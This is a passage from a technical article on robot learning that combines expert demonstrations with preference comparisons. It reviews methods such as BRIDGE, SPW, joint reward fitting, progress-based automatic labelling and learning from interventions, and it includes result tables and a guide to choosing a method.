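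In further tests on Reacher, a very large radius made BRIDGE perform like the competing method, while a very small one excluded the good policies and left regret that more comparisons could not remove. The feature map also mattered a great deal. BRIDGE did best with features close to the true reward (squared distance to the target and squared effort). It did worse with the final state alone and with the average state and action, which do not determine squared effort.

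The third test varied the expert's quality in the grid. The researchers replaced some of the expert's actions with random ones and recorded what share of the candidate policies stayed in the confidence set:

| Demonstrations | No random actions | 10% random | 20% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 20 | 92.4% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| 40 | 58.5% | 80.4% | 95.3% |
| 80 | 28.9% | 66.3% | 92.0% |
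| 1,000 | 8.0% | 65.6% | 95.4% |

More demonstrations keep narrowing the search if the expert takes no random actions, but if 10% or 20% of the expert's actions are random, going from 80 demonstrations to 1,000 narrows it no further. After 80 flawed demonstrations, collecting comparisons is probably a better use of the remaining budget than collecting more demonstrations.

### One reward fitted to both kinds of data

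BRIDGE uses the demonstrations first and the comparisons afterwards. An older idea is to fit one reward to everything at once. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, maximise

w × (fit of the policy to the demonstrations) + (fit of the reward to the comparisons)

on the condition that the policy is the best one for that reward, with a penalty for leaving a starting policy. Both fits are average log-probabilities. Training alternates between improving the policy under the current reward and adjusting the reward to fit both sets of data. Setting w to zero gives back the standard procedure, in which only comparisons shape the reward.

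In the cup problem, a demonstration of B and a comparison in which A is preferred to C together show that the penalty for a spill is between two and five minutes, a range that neither gives alone.

Joint fitting works less well when the two kinds of data disagree. Suppose only routes A and B are open, and the same person always takes A out of habit in demonstrations but always prefers B in comparisons. With a starting policy that takes each route half the time and a penalty strength of 1, the best joint fit has the robot take B with probability 1 / (1 + w), where w is the weight on the demonstrations. At w = 1 the probability is 50%, which matches neither the person's behaviour nor their judgement. At w = 0.1 it is 91%. The choice of w therefore has to reflect how far to trust each source, which can't be determined from the data.

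Li and colleagues report that joint training beat the staged procedure on language-model and simulated-robot tasks, particularly when one kind of data was scarce or poor. They also describe a 2018 study of Atari games in which a simpler method of combining demonstrations with comparisons usually worked much better than using either alone.

### Finding the moment that mattered

A demonstration gives guidance at every step, so it might help to locate the moment in a clip that earned the preference. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a method called SPW on this idea. For each step t of a labelled clip, it finds the most similar state and action in the demonstrations and records the distance d. The step then gets the weight

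exp(−d / τ) / (the sum of exp(−d / τ) over all steps in the clip)

and the clip's score in the Bradley-Terry formula becomes the weighted sum of its rewards. With τ = 0.7, which worked best, three steps at distances of 0, 1 and 2 get weights of 0.77, 0.18 and 0.04. A very large τ gives every step the same weight, and SPW becomes the ordinary method.

The researchers tested it on eight simulated robot-arm tasks with one demonstration each and a fixed set of recordings. These are the success rates averaged over the eight tasks:

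| Method | 100 comparisons | 200 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only, standard reward model | 45.2% | 42.5% |
| Comparisons only, arranged into ranked lists | 54.2% | 56.1% |
| Clone first, then comparisons | 41.5% | 41.5% |
| Reward from the demonstration first, then comparisons | 30.0% | 31.0% |
| Extra artificial pairs that favour the expert | 47.2% | 44.9% |
| SPW | 62.1% | 68.7% |

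Success rates on a single task often varied by more than ten percentage points between runs, but SPW's lead was large. With 200 human labels, SPW reached 56% on closing a box, compared with 19% for Preference Transformer, and 70% on sweeping an object into a hole, compared with 39%.

Cloning the demonstration first did no better than ignoring it. That seems to contradict both the Atari results and BRIDGE. Gao and colleagues suggest that a policy or reward trained first on the demonstration overfits it. One demonstration is very little to clone from, and their learner couldn't practise, so the result is weak evidence about a robot with 20 demonstrations and a simulator.

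SPW's performance also depends on how it uses its weights. When the researchers instead used the same weights to spread a clip's total reward over its steps, as Hindsight PRIOR does, the success rate on one sweeping task with 200 comparisons fell from 75% to 37%.

However, the formula gives most weight to moments that resemble the expert, so it gives little to a decisive mistake. In the ten-minute clip where the robot spills in the fourth minute, if the other nine minutes match a demonstration exactly and the spill is at a distance of 2, the minute with the spill gets about one seventeenth of the weight of any other minute. The label then mostly changes the reward for minutes when nothing went wrong. SPW is probably better suited to tasks where a clip wins by reaching a key stage than to tasks where it loses by a single mistake.

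### Labels without a labeller

With enough structure in the task, demonstrations can replace the labeller altogether. Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, let a cloned policy make several hundred attempts, then label pairs of clips automatically:

1. Compare the camera images from each attempt with those in a demonstration, and estimate at every moment how much of the demonstration the robot has covered in the right order.
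2. Score a clip by how much that progress rises between its start and its end.
3. Repeat this for several demonstrations and keep the highest score, so that a clip can follow any of them.
4. Prefer the clip with the higher score, and discard pairs whose scores are close.
5. Train the policy on the labels with contrastive preference learning.

The second step can change which clip scores higher. Suppose that progress rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and then 0.5 in one short clip, while in another the robot stands still at 0.8. Adding up the progress at the last two moments gives 0.8 for the first clip and 1.6 for the second, so the clip of the idle robot scores higher. Adding up the rises in progress instead gives 0.4 and 0, which ranks the clips correctly.

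The starting policies succeeded about 40% of the time. The main version used about 120 demonstrations and 500 attempts per task:

| Task | Starting policy | Labels from summed progress | Labels from the rise in progress | The same, with 40 demonstrations | Labels from Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 44.0% | 32.0% | 96.7% | 95.3% | 38.7% |
| Move a can | 42.7% | 70.7% | 89.3% | 88.0% | 85.3% |
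| Put a square nut on a rod | 39.3% | 42.0% | 72.0% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

The comparison with Robometer suggests that a few demonstrations of the actual task can be more useful than a lot of data about other tasks. Scoring an attempt with the demonstrations was also about 31 times as fast as with Robometer.

The method also worked with a large pretrained robot model, given only 5 demonstrations and 20 attempts for each of ten household tasks. Average success rose from 50.5% to 72.1%. Cloning the demonstrations and the successful attempts reached 64.8%, but required a signal from the simulator showing which attempts had succeeded. Neither approach could put two coffee pots on a stove. All 20 attempts at that task had failed, and comparing failed attempts wasn't enough to find a way to succeed.

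These labels help because they cover the policy's own attempts, including its mistakes, which the demonstrations leave out, but they contain no new information about what the expert wants. Like Robometer's training pairs, they can't show which of two successful attempts the expert would prefer. If every demonstration follows route B, a trip along D may look like no progress, although the expert would be just as happy with it. Luu and colleagues add that the method may misjudge tasks in which the robot has to go backwards before going forwards.

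### Turning interventions into comparisons

When a person takes over from a robot, their action is both a demonstration and evidence that they prefer it to what the robot was about to do. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) use this preference to teach the robot about places it hasn't yet reached.

Their system predicts where the robot will go if it repeats its current action and draws that path on the person's screen. Suppose the path runs into a wall and the person steers left. The system clones the left turn in the current state. It also records a preference for turning left over going straight, both in the current state and in the next L predicted states, which are closer to the wall. The policy trains on the sum of the cloning loss and a preference loss.

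DAgger would need the robot to approach the wall before the expert could label those states. Here one intervention labels them in advance, but the labels are guesses, because nobody asked the person what they would do there. If L is too small, the dangerous states go unlabelled, and if it is too large, some states are labelled "turn left" when the right move is to straighten up. The paper proves a bound on the policy's shortfall that depends on how much the labelled states differ from those the policy visits and how often the copied action is wrong. In a driving simulator and on simulated robot arms, with both programs and people as experts, the method needed less monitoring and fewer demonstrations than an earlier method that learned from interventions.

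### When the expert's behaviour is the wrong target

People sometimes collect comparisons to train a policy that does better than the demonstrations. One example is the person who always drives route A but prefers B when shown both. Measured by minutes and spills, B and D are 2.24 away from A, and C is 5.1 away. If BRIDGE keeps only policies within a distance of 2 of the clone, A is the only route left and the comparisons cannot change the result. With a radius of 2.5, BRIDGE also keeps B and D, which the comparisons favour, and the robot's value rises from −5 to −3.

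More demonstrations make this worse. The radius is supposed to shrink in proportion to 1/√n. If it were 10/√n, 16 demonstrations of A would give a radius of 2.5 and 25 would give a radius of 2, so nine more trips along the wrong route would rule out the right one. Random mistakes are less dangerous than a consistent habit. In the grid test they left the confidence set wide, which leaves more policies to choose between using comparisons, whereas a habit produces a small set around the wrong policy. The regret bound doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the expert is optimal.

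With the other combinations, the policy picks up the habit to different degrees. Automatic labels based on progress along A would mark B as worse, and no person corrects them. SPW keeps the person's labels but gives most weight to the moments that look like A. Joint training can follow the comparisons if w is small. A penalty for moving away from a cloned reference policy is less strict than a hard limit, because it discourages B without ruling it out.

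It is worth checking for this problem with blind pairs before choosing a method. If the demonstrators often reject their own trajectories, the demonstrations should only provide a starting point. The confidence set then needs to be wide or the penalty weak, and the alternatives being compared have to include behaviour better than the demonstrations.

### Choosing a method

The boundaries in this table are rough, because most of the evidence comes from simulations and each study used different tasks.

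| Demonstrations | Demonstrator | Cost of comparisons | Access to the environment | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds or more, covering the task well | Good | Any | None needed for training | Clone, and save the comparisons for testing |
| About 2 to 30 | Good | Low | Simulator or safe practice | Clone, then ask about policies near the clone, as BRIDGE does |
| One or a few | Good | A few hundred labels are affordable | Fixed recordings only | Use the demonstrations to weight the steps in each comparison, as SPW does |
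| 5 to 120 per task | Good | Too high | The robot can make its own attempts and sometimes succeeds | Generate labels from progress along the demonstrations |
| Few, but the expert can watch the robot | Good | Low during supervision | Live, with a person able to take over | Learn from interventions, both as actions to copy and as comparisons |
| Plenty of one kind of data and little of the other | Reliable enough to weight | Moderate | Practice needed | Fit one reward to both, and test several values of w |
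| Any number | Poor at the task but a good judge | Low | Simulator or safe practice | Start from the clone, allow large departures, and let the comparisons decide |
| Any number | Poor at the task | Too high | Any, if a sensor or program can measure success | Remove failed demonstrations, then clone the rest |
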